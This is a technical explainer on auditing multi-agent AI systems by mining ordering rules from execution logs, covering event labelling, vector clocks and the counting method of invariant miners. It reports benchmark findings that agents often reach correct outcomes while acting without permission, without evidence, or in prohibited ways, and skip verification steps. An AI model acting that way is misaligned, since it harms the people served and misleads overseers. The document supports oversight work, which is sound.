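# Auditing multi-agent AI systems by mining invariants from execution logs

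## Rules inferred from logs, and why auditors want them

Invariant mining is a technique in which software infers rules about a system from records of many past runs. It looks for regularities that hold in all of them, such as a payment always coming after an approval, so nobody has to write the rules down first. Researchers developed the technique for ordinary programs from the late 1990s onwards and later extended it to distributed systems, in which several computers work at once and coordinate by sending messages. Multi-agent AI systems have much the same structure, so an auditor (anyone whose job is to check how a system behaves) can try the technique on them too. Most of the evidence about its strengths and weaknesses still comes from conventional software, and studies on AI agents are recent and few.

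### A team of agents and its log

An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tool to call, what to write to another agent, and when to stop. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Each has its own tools and memory, and learns about the others' work from their messages. The following small example from software development is slightly adapted from *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026).

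An Orchestrator assigns a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) to two checkers. The TestRunner runs the test suite on the patch, and the Security agent scans it for vulnerabilities. They work in parallel, and each reports when it is done. Either may send a second report that corrects the first, for instance when a later test fails. A Committer receives the reports and either merges the patch into the code base or rejects it.

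An auditor who has never seen the design of this system might hope to find two rules in its records:

- Every merge comes after a passed test.
- No Security report crosses a merge. Whenever a run contains both, either news of the report had reached the Committer before it merged, or news of the merge had reached Security before it reported.

The second rule excludes a case that Bollig describes for test results. The Committer receives a pass and merges the patch while a message about a later failure is still in transit. The Committer did nothing wrong given the information it had, but the broken patch is now in the code base.

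Bollig writes the merge condition by hand and makes it stricter than the first rule above. The test result must be for the exact version proposed for merging, the Committer must know of no later failure, and matching conditions apply to the security scan. The Committer evaluates the condition when it makes its decision. Mining instead infers a candidate rule from observed behaviour.

An event is one recorded step of one agent, such as a tool call, a message sent or a decision. An event type combines a label for similar events with the agent that produced them, so "Committer merges" is one type and "TestRunner passes" is another. A run is one execution of the whole system on one task. A trace is the record of one run, and a log is a collection of traces. *Mining Temporal Invariants from Partially Ordered Logs* (Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues, 2011) defines the logs of distributed systems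 in nearly the same terms, with computers in place of agents. A mined invariant, or mined rule, is a rule that fits the recorded runs but may not hold for the system in general.

Logs are produced by instrumentation, which is code placed around the system's operations that writes a record whenever one of them takes place. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes instrumentation that follows the whole run, captures single calls to a model or tool, or records the messages and handovers between agents. The records combine structured data (the kind of step, the model's identifier, which step called which) with free text such as prompts and replies. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists memory items, generated claims and the stated reasons for a tool call among the material agents produce that the usual formats for software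 traces do not fully capture.

An auditor needs little of a log's text to check whether every merge comes after a passed test. The auditor only needs to know which agent took each step and which steps came before which others. One step comes before another if the same agent did both in that order, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. But even a long log can lack information an audit needs. For example, Wang and colleagues treat permissions as a separate item because a log can identify every agent without recording what each was allowed to do.

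### Why the result is not enough

The easiest audit checks only the outcome, which here means that the patch is in and the program works. A system can pass this audit even if its Committer never waited for the tests. Measurements on single agents suggest that correct outcomes with violations like this are common.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one. The agent had to obtain a walker for a patient, for instance, and get the patient's consent before sending records to anyone. A deterministic program checked every action as the agent took it. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of these the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or wrote without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited;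 some runs broke rules in more than one of these ways. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so while following the rules in only 52.5%.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a simulated airline conversation in which an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave the agent a perfect score because the final state of the database was correct. AgentPex, the paper's checking tool, flagged several departures from procedure. Most were minor problems with tone and message format, but the agent had also never looked up the reservations again to confirm that they were cancelled. If a cancellation had failed silently, the customer would have received the same cheerful message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached by violating mandatory constraints.

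A team of agents can reach a good result by a bad process in more ways than a single agent can. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests for three things that a merged patch doesn't show: whether the agents respected their constraints, whether information passed between them intact, and whether they agreed through reasoning or by deferring to one another.

### Why nobody can read all the traces

An auditor could read the traces instead, but this is slow and expensive. For *TRAIL* (2025), a set of agent traces with marked errors, annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for a first pass through each trace and 20 more for each of four rounds of verification, nearly two hours in all. *MAADBench* (2026) puts the cost at about $38 a trace, and reports that the 184 traces of another dataset took 84.3 person-hours, or about 27 minutes each. Sharma and colleagues note that real deployments can generate thousands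 of traces a day. A thousand traces would take about 1,900 person-hours at the first rate and 460 at the second.

Reading only a sample of the logs would reduce the work, but even careful readers disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators independently labelled each of 536 cases, and a fourth then settled the final label. All three annotators' labels fully matched the final one in 34.89% of cases, and none fully matched it in 18.66%. A full match required the same set of failure categories, the same main category and the same faulty step, so these figures show that agreement is hard to reach but overstate how often the annotators saw entirely different things.

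Help from a language model makes annotating traces feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent traces with more than 63,000 steps in total, and calls purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive. A model drafted the labels, two people reviewed each failed trace, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was between 0.78 and 0.94). But both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers assessed multi-agent industrial workflows without seeing the model's verdict. They agreed with it in 64.9% of cases in one group and 59.7% in the other.

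Explicit rules give a human or machine reader something firmer to check. In AgentPex, a language model extracts the requirements stated outright in the agents' prompts, using a separate call for each kind of rule, and further calls judge the trace against the resulting lists. This works for requirements that somebody wrote down. But suppose the Committer has always waited for the Security report, although no prompt tells it to. That pattern may be what keeps vulnerable code out, and it appears only in the log. Mining can reveal it, and an ordinary program can then check every new trace for it without needing a person or model to judge.

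### Fitting the log and holding of the system

A log of 200 runs might show that every merge came after a passed test. The Committer may refuse to merge without a pass, or the tests may simply have passed in every run before the Committer decided whether to merge. A miner would report the same rule in either case because the logs are identical. The rule describes a safeguard only if the Committer enforces it. Otherwise, the Committer could merge before the tests pass when the test server is slow.

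A rule mined from logs may hold only for the runs that were recorded. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, recorded the values of a program's variables at chosen points, tested a set of possible relationships against them, and dropped a relationship as soon as one recorded value contradicted it. They tried the method on a textbook program that adds up the numbers in a list. It recovered the properties that the textbook gives for the program, but it also reported that the list always has between 7 and 13 entries, which was true only of the 100 test lists they had generated. When they drew the lists from a different distribution, the output came close to the textbook's properties alone.

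Their tool, Daikon, reports "likely invariants" for this reason. It also uses a statistical filter to discard properties that could easily have arisen by chance. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a false invariant that Daikon still reported. Daikon reported that a certain data structure never contains an empty reference. The structure accepts empty references, but the test suite had never tried one. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues still considered the report useful because it pointed to a gap in the tests. An auditor can likewise treat a surprising rule as a hint about which situations the log leaves out.

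### From debugged programs to teams of agents

Daikon's rules concern values at a point in a program. Rules about the order of steps came in 2002 with *Mining Specifications*, by Ammons, Bodík and Larus. The paper introduced specification mining, the inference of a formal description of correct behaviour from traces. Its premise was that a working program is "well enough debugged" to give strong hints of the correct protocol. If most uses of a software library are right, the common pattern is probably right too, and a miner can recover it even from traces that contain some errors.

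Their own experiment cast doubt on the premise. They wanted to recover a documented rule for cut-and-paste in X11, a windowing system, which requires a program to pass along the timestamp of the user action that triggered the request. The miner missed the rule when it was trained on traces from all the programs at once, because several of them broke it. They then went through 16 programs one at a time. An expert approved an initial mined description, the tool checked the next program against it, and the expert investigated every mismatch. Of the 15 programs checked this way, 11 failed. Six had done something legitimate that the description did not yet cover, three had broken the rule harmlessly because they used the mechanism for their own purposes, and two had real bugs.

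The premise is even less reliable for AI agents. The errors in a widely distributed program have been found and fixed over years of use, while a new team of agents may have had no such history. Vasudevan and colleagues found that more than a quarter of successful runs can break procedure, so a breach may be common enough to be mistaken for normal behavior.

Beschastnikh and colleagues extended ordering rules to distributed systems, where the order of lines in a log file can mislead because two machines may act independently. In their example, two clients compete for a single plane ticket. From five traces, their method finds the sensible rule that the server never sells a ticket after announcing that it has sold out. It also finds that every purchase request leads to a "sold out" message. They mark this rule as a false positive because it held only because, in each trace, either a second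 customer happened to ask for a ticket or nobody tried to buy one.

The field has grown a good deal since. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, reviewed 110 papers on mining rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events, and in related formalisms. One use they list is especially relevant to auditors, finding behaviour caused by design errors or planted malicious code. Applying this kind of mining to AI agents is very recent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) derives small state machines from the traces of language-model agents. These diagrams show which steps can follow which, and the paper uses them to predict failures, among other things.

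### The steps of an audit

Applied to the code-review team, an audit by mined rules has six steps.

1. Record the runs, with instrumentation on all four agents and on the messages between them.
2. Order the events, so that for any two of them it is clear whether one came before the other or neither did.
3. Mine the log: let the software try out candidate rules on pairs of event types and keep those that fit.
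4. Filter the result. Many mined rules are trivial (the TestRunner starts the tests before it reports on them), follow from other rules, or rest on a handful of occasions.
5. Check new runs against the rules that remain, and keep the events behind each breach as evidence.
6. Judge each breach. A merge without an earlier passed test may be a fault, a permitted exception for a patch that only corrects a comment, or a sign that the rule was too narrow from the start, and somebody who knows what the system is for has to decide which.

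## Turning agent runs into ordered events

Before a miner can look for rules, each run must be converted into a set of labelled events with a causal order. The labels come from the recorded text and tool calls, and the order comes mostly from the recorded messages. Errors at this stage are hard to spot later, because a miner will also produce neat-looking rules from mislabelled or misordered events.

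### From messages to event types

The TestRunner may report "All 212 tests green, good to go" in one run and "Suite passed" in the next. Some procedure has to decide that both belong to the same event type, "TestRunner passes". *Automata from Agent Traces* uses a fixed list of rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the message contains a tool call, the tool's name becomes the label.
2. If the text contains an action tag, a marker that names the action, the tag becomes the label.
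3. If the agent writes its commands in blocks of code, the command becomes the label.
4. If nothing else fits, the label combines the sender's role, such as user or assistant, with the kind of content.

The labels differ across the paper's twelve datasets, with between 6 and 42 labels per dataset. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the procedure sorts raw commands into groups such as search, edit and execute, and adds the type of message, which gives 24 labels. For Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, it combines the role of the acting agent with the type of action, which gives eight labels.

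These rules always give the same message the same label, but they handle reports in plain prose poorly. Under rule 4, reports of a passed test and a failed one would both be labelled "assistant text". An auditor can avoid this by having the agents report through a tool call with a status field. Otherwise a language model has to read each report and choose the label. Wang and colleagues warn that such semantic labels are unstable, because changing the setup of the analysis can change how a record is labelled or split. An unstable label can look like a change in the agents' behaviour. For example, if the model once labels "Suite passed" as "TestRunner comments", the next merge will seem to lack a passed test.

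Wang and colleagues also caution against trusting a common format. Two frameworks may both log "task complete", but in one it means that the tests passed, and in the other only that the test program stopped running. Converting both logs to the same format doesn't remove that difference.

### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

If the procedure labels both passes and failures "TestRunner reports", the miner will find that every merge comes after a TestRunner report. That rule will hold even in a run where the report was a failure and the Committer merged anyway. A label that includes the patch number, such as "TestRunner passes patch 4171", is too specific. It occurs in a single run, so no pattern containing it can repeat across runs. For the code-review team, a useful label keeps the agent and the result but leaves out the patch number and the report's wording.

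A state machine can fit the log well even when its labels leave out useful information. *Automata from Agent Traces* repeated its analysis with labels that kept only the sender's role, which left two labels for SWE-agent. The resulting state machine still reproduced unseen traces perfectly, because there is little to get wrong with two labels. But role-only labels made the state machines worse at predicting which runs would fail. On the four datasets where role-only labeling left three or fewer distinct labels, the finer labels raised the prediction score by 0.05 to 0.20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference was smaller on the other datasets. Coarse labels may harm ordering rules more than failure prediction, because a rule about passed tests can't exist if no label stands for a passed test.

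Even a well-chosen label doesn't record which object the event was about. In an example from Bollig, somebody changes a patch after it has passed the tests. The log then shows "TestRunner passes" followed by "Committer merges", which is the right order, but the pass belongs to the old version. Bollig's hand-written merge condition prevents this by checking the version, and the TestRunner resets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so that an old pass no longer counts. A miner that looks only at pairs of labels can't check the version or track the status. The simplest fix is to split each run into one trace per version before mining, which works only if every record includes the version's identifier.

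### Where the recording takes place

Instrumentation works at three levels: run, call and message. Recording runs gives all steps in a run a shared identifier, so that a merge and the test before it appear in the same trace. Recording calls captures the inputs and outputs of models and tools, such as the list of tests and their results. Recording messages captures who sent what to whom, which is the main information needed to establish the causal order between agents.

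Messages are the level that current tools handle least consistently. Wang and colleagues find that logging tools cover activity inside a single agent extensively, but often fail to preserve the connections between agents. If the TestRunner's records contain the entry "report sent" and the Committer's contain "report received", an auditor can put the two events in order only if something shows that both entries refer to the same report. If a channel always delivers messages in the order they were sent, the auditor can pair the first send with the first receipt, the second with the second, and so on. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, define message exchange with this ordering. In Bollig's later work, messages may overtake one another, and then each message needs its own identifier.

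Instrumentation can sit inside or outside the agents' framework. Wrappers around the framework's functions can record which agent made a call, but they miss whatever happens outside the framework. AgentSight, a tool described by Wang and colleagues, monitors the encrypted connections to the model and activity in the operating system's kernel, so it can detect when an agent changes a file through a shell command. But records collected outside the framework usually contain less information about the agents, so someone still has to work out which agent was responsible.

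### Why parent-child links are not enough

Many tracing tools, including those built on the OpenTelemetry standard, record each operation as a span with a start and an end, and link it to the parent span that started it. The resulting tree leaves out much of the causal order between operations.

In the code-review team, the Orchestrator may start all three other agents. Their spans are then siblings under the Orchestrator's span, and no link connects the passed test to the merge, although the Committer merged because of the TestRunner's report. Making the Committer's span a child of the TestRunner's would add that link but leave out the one to Security, because the merge depends on both reports and a span can have only one parent. The Orchestrator also keeps working after it starts the TestRunner, and the tree alone doesn't show which of its later steps came before the test result and which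 came after.

Some tracing formats, including OpenTelemetry, allow additional links between spans. A link for each message would fill the gap if the instrumentation recorded it.

### Vector clocks

Distributed systems have a standard solution, the vector clock. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system including itself. Beschastnikh and colleagues give three rules for updating it:

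1. Every agent starts with all its counters at zero.
2. When an agent produces an event, it adds one to its own counter.
3. When an agent sends a message, it attaches its current clock. The receiver goes through the two clocks entry by entry and keeps the larger number in each place. It then adds one to its own counter, because receiving a message is also an event.

An event's timestamp is its agent's clock immediately after the event. Each entry counts one agent's events in the causal past of this event, which includes the event itself. Bollig proves this property for the clocks in his system and has had the proof checked by computer.

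In the first run of the code-review team, everything goes well. Receiving a message, acting on it and sending the result together count as one event, as in Beschastnikh and colleagues' diagrams, to keep the numbers small. The entries stand for the Orchestrator, the TestRunner, Security and the Committer, in that order.

| Event in run 1 | Clock |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator assigns the patch | [1,0,0,0] |
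| TestRunner passes | [1,1,0,0] |
| Security clears | [1,0,1,0] |
| Committer merges | [1,1,1,1] |

The TestRunner receives [1,0,0,0] with its assignment and adds one in its own place, giving [1,1,0,0]. Security does the same and gets [1,0,1,0]. The Committer receives both clocks, takes the larger number in each place to get [1,1,1,0], and adds one in its own place, so the merge has the clock [1,1,1,1]. If every receipt counted as a separate event, the merge would have the clock [1,2,2,3], but the order of the events in the table would be the same.

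To compare two events, an auditor compares their clocks. Event *e* with clock *C* comes before event *f* with clock *C′* exactly when

C[i] ≤ C′[i] for every agent i, and C[j] < C′[j] for at least one agent j.

The pass comes before the merge because no entry of [1,1,0,0] is larger than its counterpart in [1,1,1,1] and two are smaller. The pass and the security clearance are concurrent, meaning neither comes before the other, because the pass has the larger second entry and the clearance has the larger third.

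The clocks track whether information could have reached an agent, not whether the agent used it. A Committer that received the test report and ignored it would have the same clock as one that studied it.

The language models don't need to handle any of this. The framework can attach the clocks to messages, or a program can compute them after the run from each agent's sequence of events and the matched messages. When Bollig measured the first method on the code-review workflow, the bookkeeping took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message, including the data needed to evaluate the merge condition. Both are small compared with the time and text of a single language model call.

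### A failure report still on its way

Bollig's example of a merge that crosses a later failure report shows why the clocks are useful. After the TestRunner's pass reaches the Committer, the TestRunner continues testing, finds a regression, and sends a second report. While this report is in transit, the Orchestrator proposes merging the patch, which triggers the Committer's decision. The pass is still the latest result available to the Committer, so the merge condition holds.

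If a logging service sorts all entries by send time, the failure appears before the merge. An auditor reading the log in order would conclude that the Committer had ignored a failed test, and Bollig points out that a monitor working from such a log would have blocked the merge.

This is run 2, which leaves out the separate proposal to keep the numbers comparable with run 1. The failure has the clock [1,2,0,0] and the merge has [1,1,1,1]. The failure's clock is higher in the second position and lower in the third and fourth, so the two events are concurrent, and the Committer cannot have known about the failure when it merged the patch. When the failure report arrives, the Committer's clock becomes [1,2,1,2], which comes after both. From this event onwards, an auditor can fairly ask what the Committer did about the failure, for instance whether it withdrew the patch. Separately, the auditor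 can raise with the workflow's designer that the workflow permits a merge while testing continues.

Sorting by arrival time would also cause errors. If the reports travel through other agents, the Committer may receive the failure before the older pass, and the tests would seem to have failed and then recovered. The clocks prevent this because no entry in the older message's clock is larger than the matching entry in the newer one's. The older message therefore cannot overwrite the Committer's more recent information about the TestRunner, even if it arrives last.

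A single sequence of lines can also suggest rules that don't exist. If a two-minute test suite and a five-minute security scan start together, every log will list the test pass before the security clearance, and a miner that uses line order will report that every clearance comes after a pass. *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (Kourani, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in business records, where a consistent but arbitrary order can put a false dependency in the resulting model. Listing every possible order instead is rarely practical, because four unordered events have 24 possible sequences and ten have more than 3.6 million.

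### Concurrent events and overlapping activities

Some methods for analysing logs use "concurrent" in its everyday sense of "at the same time". *Revealing Inherent Concurrency in Event Data* (Kourani, Park and van der Aalst, 2025) gives each activity a start time and an end time. One activity precedes another if it ends before the other starts, and if the two overlap, neither precedes the other. This can differ from causal order, since overlapping activities can be causally ordered and activities that don't overlap can be causally unrelated.

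Suppose the TestRunner works from 10:00 to 10:04 and Security from 10:05 to 10:09, each on its own assignment from the Orchestrator. Their activities don't overlap, and the tests come first by the clock. But Security received no message from the TestRunner, so the pass and the clearance are causally concurrent. In another run, the TestRunner works from 10:00 to 10:10, reports a pass at 10:03 and continues with optional checks. The Committer starts when the report arrives and merges at 10:05. The two agents' activities overlap, but the pass comes before the merge in causal order.

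The difference between ordered and concurrent events matters for a rule such as "two agents never write to the same file at the same time". If the second agent always starts writing after it receives a message that the first has finished, the writes cannot overlap. If the writes are concurrent, they may have avoided overlapping in every recorded run by luck, and a slow disk could make them overlap in a later run. Checking old logs for overlap would not reveal this risk.

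Times in a log can be wrong, too. Kourani, Park and van der Aalst describe a hospital where a nurse takes a blood sample but enters it only hours later. The patient has an X-ray that evening, but the system stores only its date, with the time as 00:00, so sorting by timestamp puts the X-ray before the blood sample. They recommend comparing such entries only by day and leaving events on the same day unordered. In agent logs, timestamps can mislead because clocks on different machines may disagree by more than the time a message takes to arrive. Vector clocks avoid this problem because they don't use the time of day.

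### Missing links and incidental ones

Vector clocks can miss the order of events if the log omits some of the communication between agents. Suppose the TestRunner writes its result to a shared file, and the Committer reads the file before merging. If the instrumentation covers only messages, the Committer receives a clock from Security but none from the TestRunner, so the merge gets the clock [1,0,1,1] instead of [1,1,1,1]. This clock is lower than the pass's clock, [1,1,0,0], in the second position but higher in the third and fourth, so the two events appear concurrent. A miner would then miss the rule that every merge comes after a passed test. If an auditor already had the rule from earlier runs, this run would seem to break it, even though the Committer acted correctly.

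The remedy is to treat the file as a channel. Writing counts as sending, reading counts as receiving, and the file carries the clock of the write that the reader sees. Beschastnikh and colleagues note that vector clocks can order events in shared-memory systems as well as message-passing ones. For AI agents, *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a trace format that includes memory reads and writes alongside messages, tool calls and delegations. That would supply the necessary records, though the paper doesn't yet report an empirical study. The paper's model also numbers all steps in one sequence, with one agent acting at each step. Treating those numbers as the causal order would recreate the problem of the sorted log, so an auditor has to compute the clocks from the messages, reads and writes.

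In practice, "concurrent" in an agent log means that the recording contains no path from one event to the other. Kourani and colleagues make the similar point in their 2026 paper that unordered events may reflect either real concurrency or uncertainty. Any unrecorded channel, such as a database, a shared code repository, or a person who tells one agent what another has done, can have the same effect as the shared file.

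Some recorded links create the opposite problem by putting events in an order that the task doesn't require. Suppose a simple Orchestrator runs one agent at a time, so it waits for the test result before it assigns the security scan. The pass has the clock [1,1,0,0], the second assignment [2,1,0,0], and the clearance [2,1,1,0]. The clearance now comes after the pass in every run. A miner will report this order as a rule, and it is true of the log, but the scan doesn't use the test result. If a developer later lets the two agents work in parallel, the rule will break even though nothing is wrong.

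Coordination software can add such links through messages that the developer didn't write. In ZipperGen, the framework that Bollig, Függer and Nowak present, a developer describes the whole workflow and the software derives a program for each agent. It also inserts control messages to coordinate the agents. In one of their examples, agent A tosses a coin to decide whether a loop continues, and agent B performs an independent step in each round. B needs a signal from A every round to know that the loop continues. As a result, each of B's steps comes after all of A's tosses from earlier rounds, even though B never uses a toss for its own work. ZipperGen's clocks treat control messages the same way as ordinary ones.

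Some orders that come from the coordination layer are deliberate safeguards, so discarding all of them would be a mistake. Bollig and colleagues mention a workflow that allows an external action only after a human has approved it, and an auditor would want to keep that rule. The auditor can mark control messages in the log and compute the order twice, with and without them. If a rule disappears without the control messages, the coordination layer keeps it true. The auditor then has to look at the workflow, or ask its developer, to learn whether anyone intended the rule.

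### Agents that create other agents

Beschastnikh and colleagues assume that the number of participants is fixed and that every participant knows it. A conventional cluster of servers often comes close to meeting this assumption, but a team of agents may not, because an agent can create helpers when a task turns out to be large. Wang and colleagues describe ReDel, a logging tool made for systems in which agents create other agents.

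The clocks can accommodate agents created during a run. An auditor who computes the clocks afterward already has the full list of agents. A live system can store the counters by agent name instead of by position and treat a missing name as zero. Creating an agent then counts as sending it a message, so the new agent starts with its creator's counters. The clocks grow as agents are added. In one of Bollig's benchmarks, going from 2 agents to 32 raised the monitoring data on each message from 1.1 to 17.0 kilobytes, though most of that data was stored results for the conditions under test, not counters.

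If the Orchestrator creates seven checkers in one run and three in the next, the label "Checker 7 passes" may occur only once in the whole log. Labelling by role, as "Checker passes", makes the runs comparable, but events with the same label can then come from different agents and may be concurrent. Vector clocks treat each agent's events as a sequence, so if one agent works on several patches at once, its parallel jobs would seem to be ordered. Bollig's solution is to give simultaneous reviews separate entries in the clock, as though different agents were doing them, or to keep the state of each patch separately.

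## How ordering and concurrency rules are mined

Once each run is a set of labelled events in causal order, a program can find rules by counting. Beschastnikh and colleagues described a program that does this for distributed systems. It tests each pair of event types for five possible relationships and reports those that hold in every recorded run. It does not use any information about what the events mean, such as what a merge or a test is. The measurements below come from simulated logs and conventional software, and the code-review log is a constructed example.

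### Five relationships between two event types

Let A and B be event types, let *a* and *b* be single events of those types in the same run, and let *a* ≺ *b* mean that *a* comes before *b* in causal order. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∄ means "there is no".

| Rule | What it requires of every run | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A is always followed by B | Every A event has a later B event | ∀a ∃b: a ≺ b |
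| A is never followed by B | No A event has a later B event | ∀a ∄b: a ≺ b |
| A always precedes B | Every B event has an earlier A event | ∀b ∃a: a ≺ b |
| A and B are always concurrent | No A event is ordered with any B event | ∀a ∀b: not a ≺ b, and not b ≺ a |
| A and B are never concurrent | Every A event is ordered with every B event | ∀a ∀b: a ≺ b or b ≺ a |

Each rule is checked within a single run, so a test in one run can't satisfy a rule about a merge in another. Beschastnikh (2013), in *Modeling Systems from Logs of their Behavior*, makes this explicit by starting each formula with "for every run in the log". A separate rule "A never precedes B" would be redundant, because it means the same as "A is never followed by B".

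Always-followed-by and always-precedes are easy to confuse. "Pass always precedes merge" means that nothing gets merged without first passing a test. "Pass is always followed by merge" means that every patch that passes eventually gets merged. The second rule would be a bad policy if Security can object, and it would also allow a merge with no test at all.

The two rules also differ in when an auditor can detect a breach. In the slides for their talk, Beschastnikh and colleagues classify always-followed-by as a liveness property (something must eventually happen) and the other four as safety properties (something must not happen). A merge without an earlier pass is a breach as soon as it occurs, but an assignment without a later clearance becomes one only when the run ends. A run that crashes or times out halfway can therefore break many always-followed-by rules even if no agent did anything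 wrong.

The method also adds an artificial START event and END event to each participant's record, so that the same rules can express that something happens in every run. For example, "Security's START is always followed by a clearance" is true exactly when every run contains a clearance.

### The counts behind each rule

The program represents each run as a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that directly follow it in causal order. In a successful run by the code-review team, arrows lead from the assignment to both the pass and the clearance, and from each of these to the merge.

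For every pair of event types, the program keeps these totals over the whole log:

- **n(A)** is the number of A events.
- **later(A,B)** is the number of A events that have at least one later B event.
- **earlier(A,B)** is the number of B events that have at least one earlier A event.
- **ordered(A,B)** is the number of pairs, each made of an A event and a B event from the same run, in which the A event comes first.
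- **possible(A,B)** is the number of such pairs whether or not they are ordered. For each run, the program multiplies the number of A events by the number of B events, and then it adds up the products.
- **shared(A,B)** records whether any run contains both types.

The paper lists seven totals because its program counts the ordered pairs twice, once in each direction. The two counts are always equal, so only one is needed.

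The program fills in the totals in two sweeps over each graph. In the forward sweep, it visits an event only after it has visited everything that leads to it. It builds a list of all the events that came earlier by combining the lists of the direct predecessors and adding those predecessors themselves. If the list for a merge contains two passes, earlier(pass, merge) goes up by one and ordered(pass, merge) by two. The backward sweep starts from the end of the run and does the same with later events. When the program has processed every run, a simple comparison decides each rule:

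| Rule | The miner reports it if |
|---|---|
| A is always followed by B | later(A,B) = n(A) |
| A is never followed by B | later(A,B) = 0 |
| A always precedes B | earlier(A,B) = n(B) |
| A and B are always concurrent | they share a run, and later(A,B) = later(B,A) = 0 |
| A and B are never concurrent | they share a run, and ordered(A,B) + ordered(B,A) = possible(A,B) |

Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's prose rather than its pseudocode, which has two mistakes. The extended version by Beschastnikh and colleagues and Beschastnikh's dissertation repeat both mistakes. The first mistake is that the pseudocode combines the predecessors' lists but never adds the predecessors themselves, so every list stays empty.

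The second mistake is in how the pseudocode records shared runs. It marks A and B as sharing a run only when it finds an A event before a B event. But an always-concurrent rule needs a shared run with no ordered pair, so a program that followed the pseudocode could never report one. The paper's examples include such rules, so the actual tool must have worked differently. According to the paper's prose, two types share a run whenever both occur in it, which a program can check by testing whether possible(A,B) is greater than zero.

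### A log of three runs

As an example, a new log contains three runs of the code-review team. In runs 1 and 3, the Orchestrator assigns a patch, the TestRunner passes it while Security concurrently clears it, and then the Committer merges it. Run 2 is otherwise the same, but the TestRunner fails the patch and the Committer rejects it.

| Candidate rule | Counts | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Assign is always followed by clear | 3 of 3 assignments have a later clearance | Yes |
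| Clear is always followed by merge | 2 of 3 clearances have a later merge | No |
| Pass always precedes merge | 2 of 2 merges have an earlier pass | Yes |
| Pass and clear are always concurrent | They share 2 runs, with no ordered pair | Yes |
| Pass and merge are never concurrent | 2 of 2 possible pairs are ordered | Yes |
| Merge is never followed by fail | No merge has a later failure | Yes |

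Run 2 alone eliminates the rule "clear is always followed by merge". The method is exact, so one exception among a million clearances would also eliminate it. Miners that tolerate exceptions need a different test.

Runs 1 and 3 each contain one pass and one merge, and run 2 contains neither. This gives two pairs to check against the rule "pass and merge are never concurrent". Both pairs are ordered, so the rule holds.

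"Pass and clear are always concurrent" means that neither checker had received the other's result when it reported. This could matter to an auditor who wants two independent checks of each patch. If Security starts reading the test results before its scan, the rule will no longer hold, even though every patch still gets both checks.

Six event types give 120 candidate rules, excluding rules that involve START or END or relate a type to itself. From twelve events, the miner outputs 44 of these rules: 3 always-followed-by, 21 never-followed-by, 9 always-precedes, 2 always-concurrent and 9 never-concurrent.

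Beschastnikh and colleagues reduce such lists by removing rules that are trivial, duplicated or covered by a stronger rule. They treat always-followed-by and always-precedes as stronger than never-concurrent when the two events happen on different machines. In this log, the filter would remove all nine never-concurrent rules, because each pair also has an always-precedes rule.

An auditor should probably turn that part of the filter off. Suppose that in a fourth run the TestRunner passes a patch and the Committer merges it while a second report of a pass is in transit. A pass came before the merge, so "pass always precedes merge" still holds, now for 3 of 3 merges. But the second pass is concurrent with the merge, so only 3 of 4 possible pairs are ordered and "pass and merge are never concurrent" fails. The always-precedes rule therefore doesn't imply the never-concurrent rule when an event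 type can occur more than once in a run. The rule that no Security report crosses a merge is a never-concurrent rule, so the filter could discard it.

### Rules about events that never meet

Eight of the 21 never-followed-by rules hold only because the two event types never occur in the same run. The miner reports a concurrency rule only if both event types occur together in at least one run, but it doesn't require this for never-followed-by rules. For example, a run with a merge and no failure satisfies the rule that a merge is never followed by a failure.

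The eight rules come from four pairs, each in both directions: pass and fail, pass and reject, fail and merge, and merge and reject. The rules differ greatly in value:

- "Merge is never followed by fail" sounds like a finding that tests don't fail after a merge. But no run contains both a merge and a failure, so the log can't show how the team behaves when a late failure arrives.
- "Pass is never followed by reject" is false of the system as designed, because the Committer should reject a patch that passes its tests but has a vulnerability.
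- "Reject is never followed by merge" may be a real safeguard, and an auditor would want to keep it.

The evidence for all three rules is the same, a count of zero from runs that never contained both events. Deleting every such rule would remove the possible safeguard along with the rules that hold by accident. It would be better to list these rules separately and ask the system's developer about them, or to arrange runs in which both events occur.

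Beschastnikh describes an automatic check, part of the tool Dynoptic, that exposes some accidental rules. In his example, one process performs step b and sends a message to a second process, which then performs step y. In another run, the first process performs a different step and sends the same message, and the second process performs step x. The miner reports that b is never followed by x. However, the second process has the same history in both runs when it receives the message, so its next step can't depend on whether b happened, and nothing prevents it from performing x after b. Dynoptic combines pieces of different runs wherever the processes and the messages in transit are in the same state, and it discards any rule that a combined run breaks.

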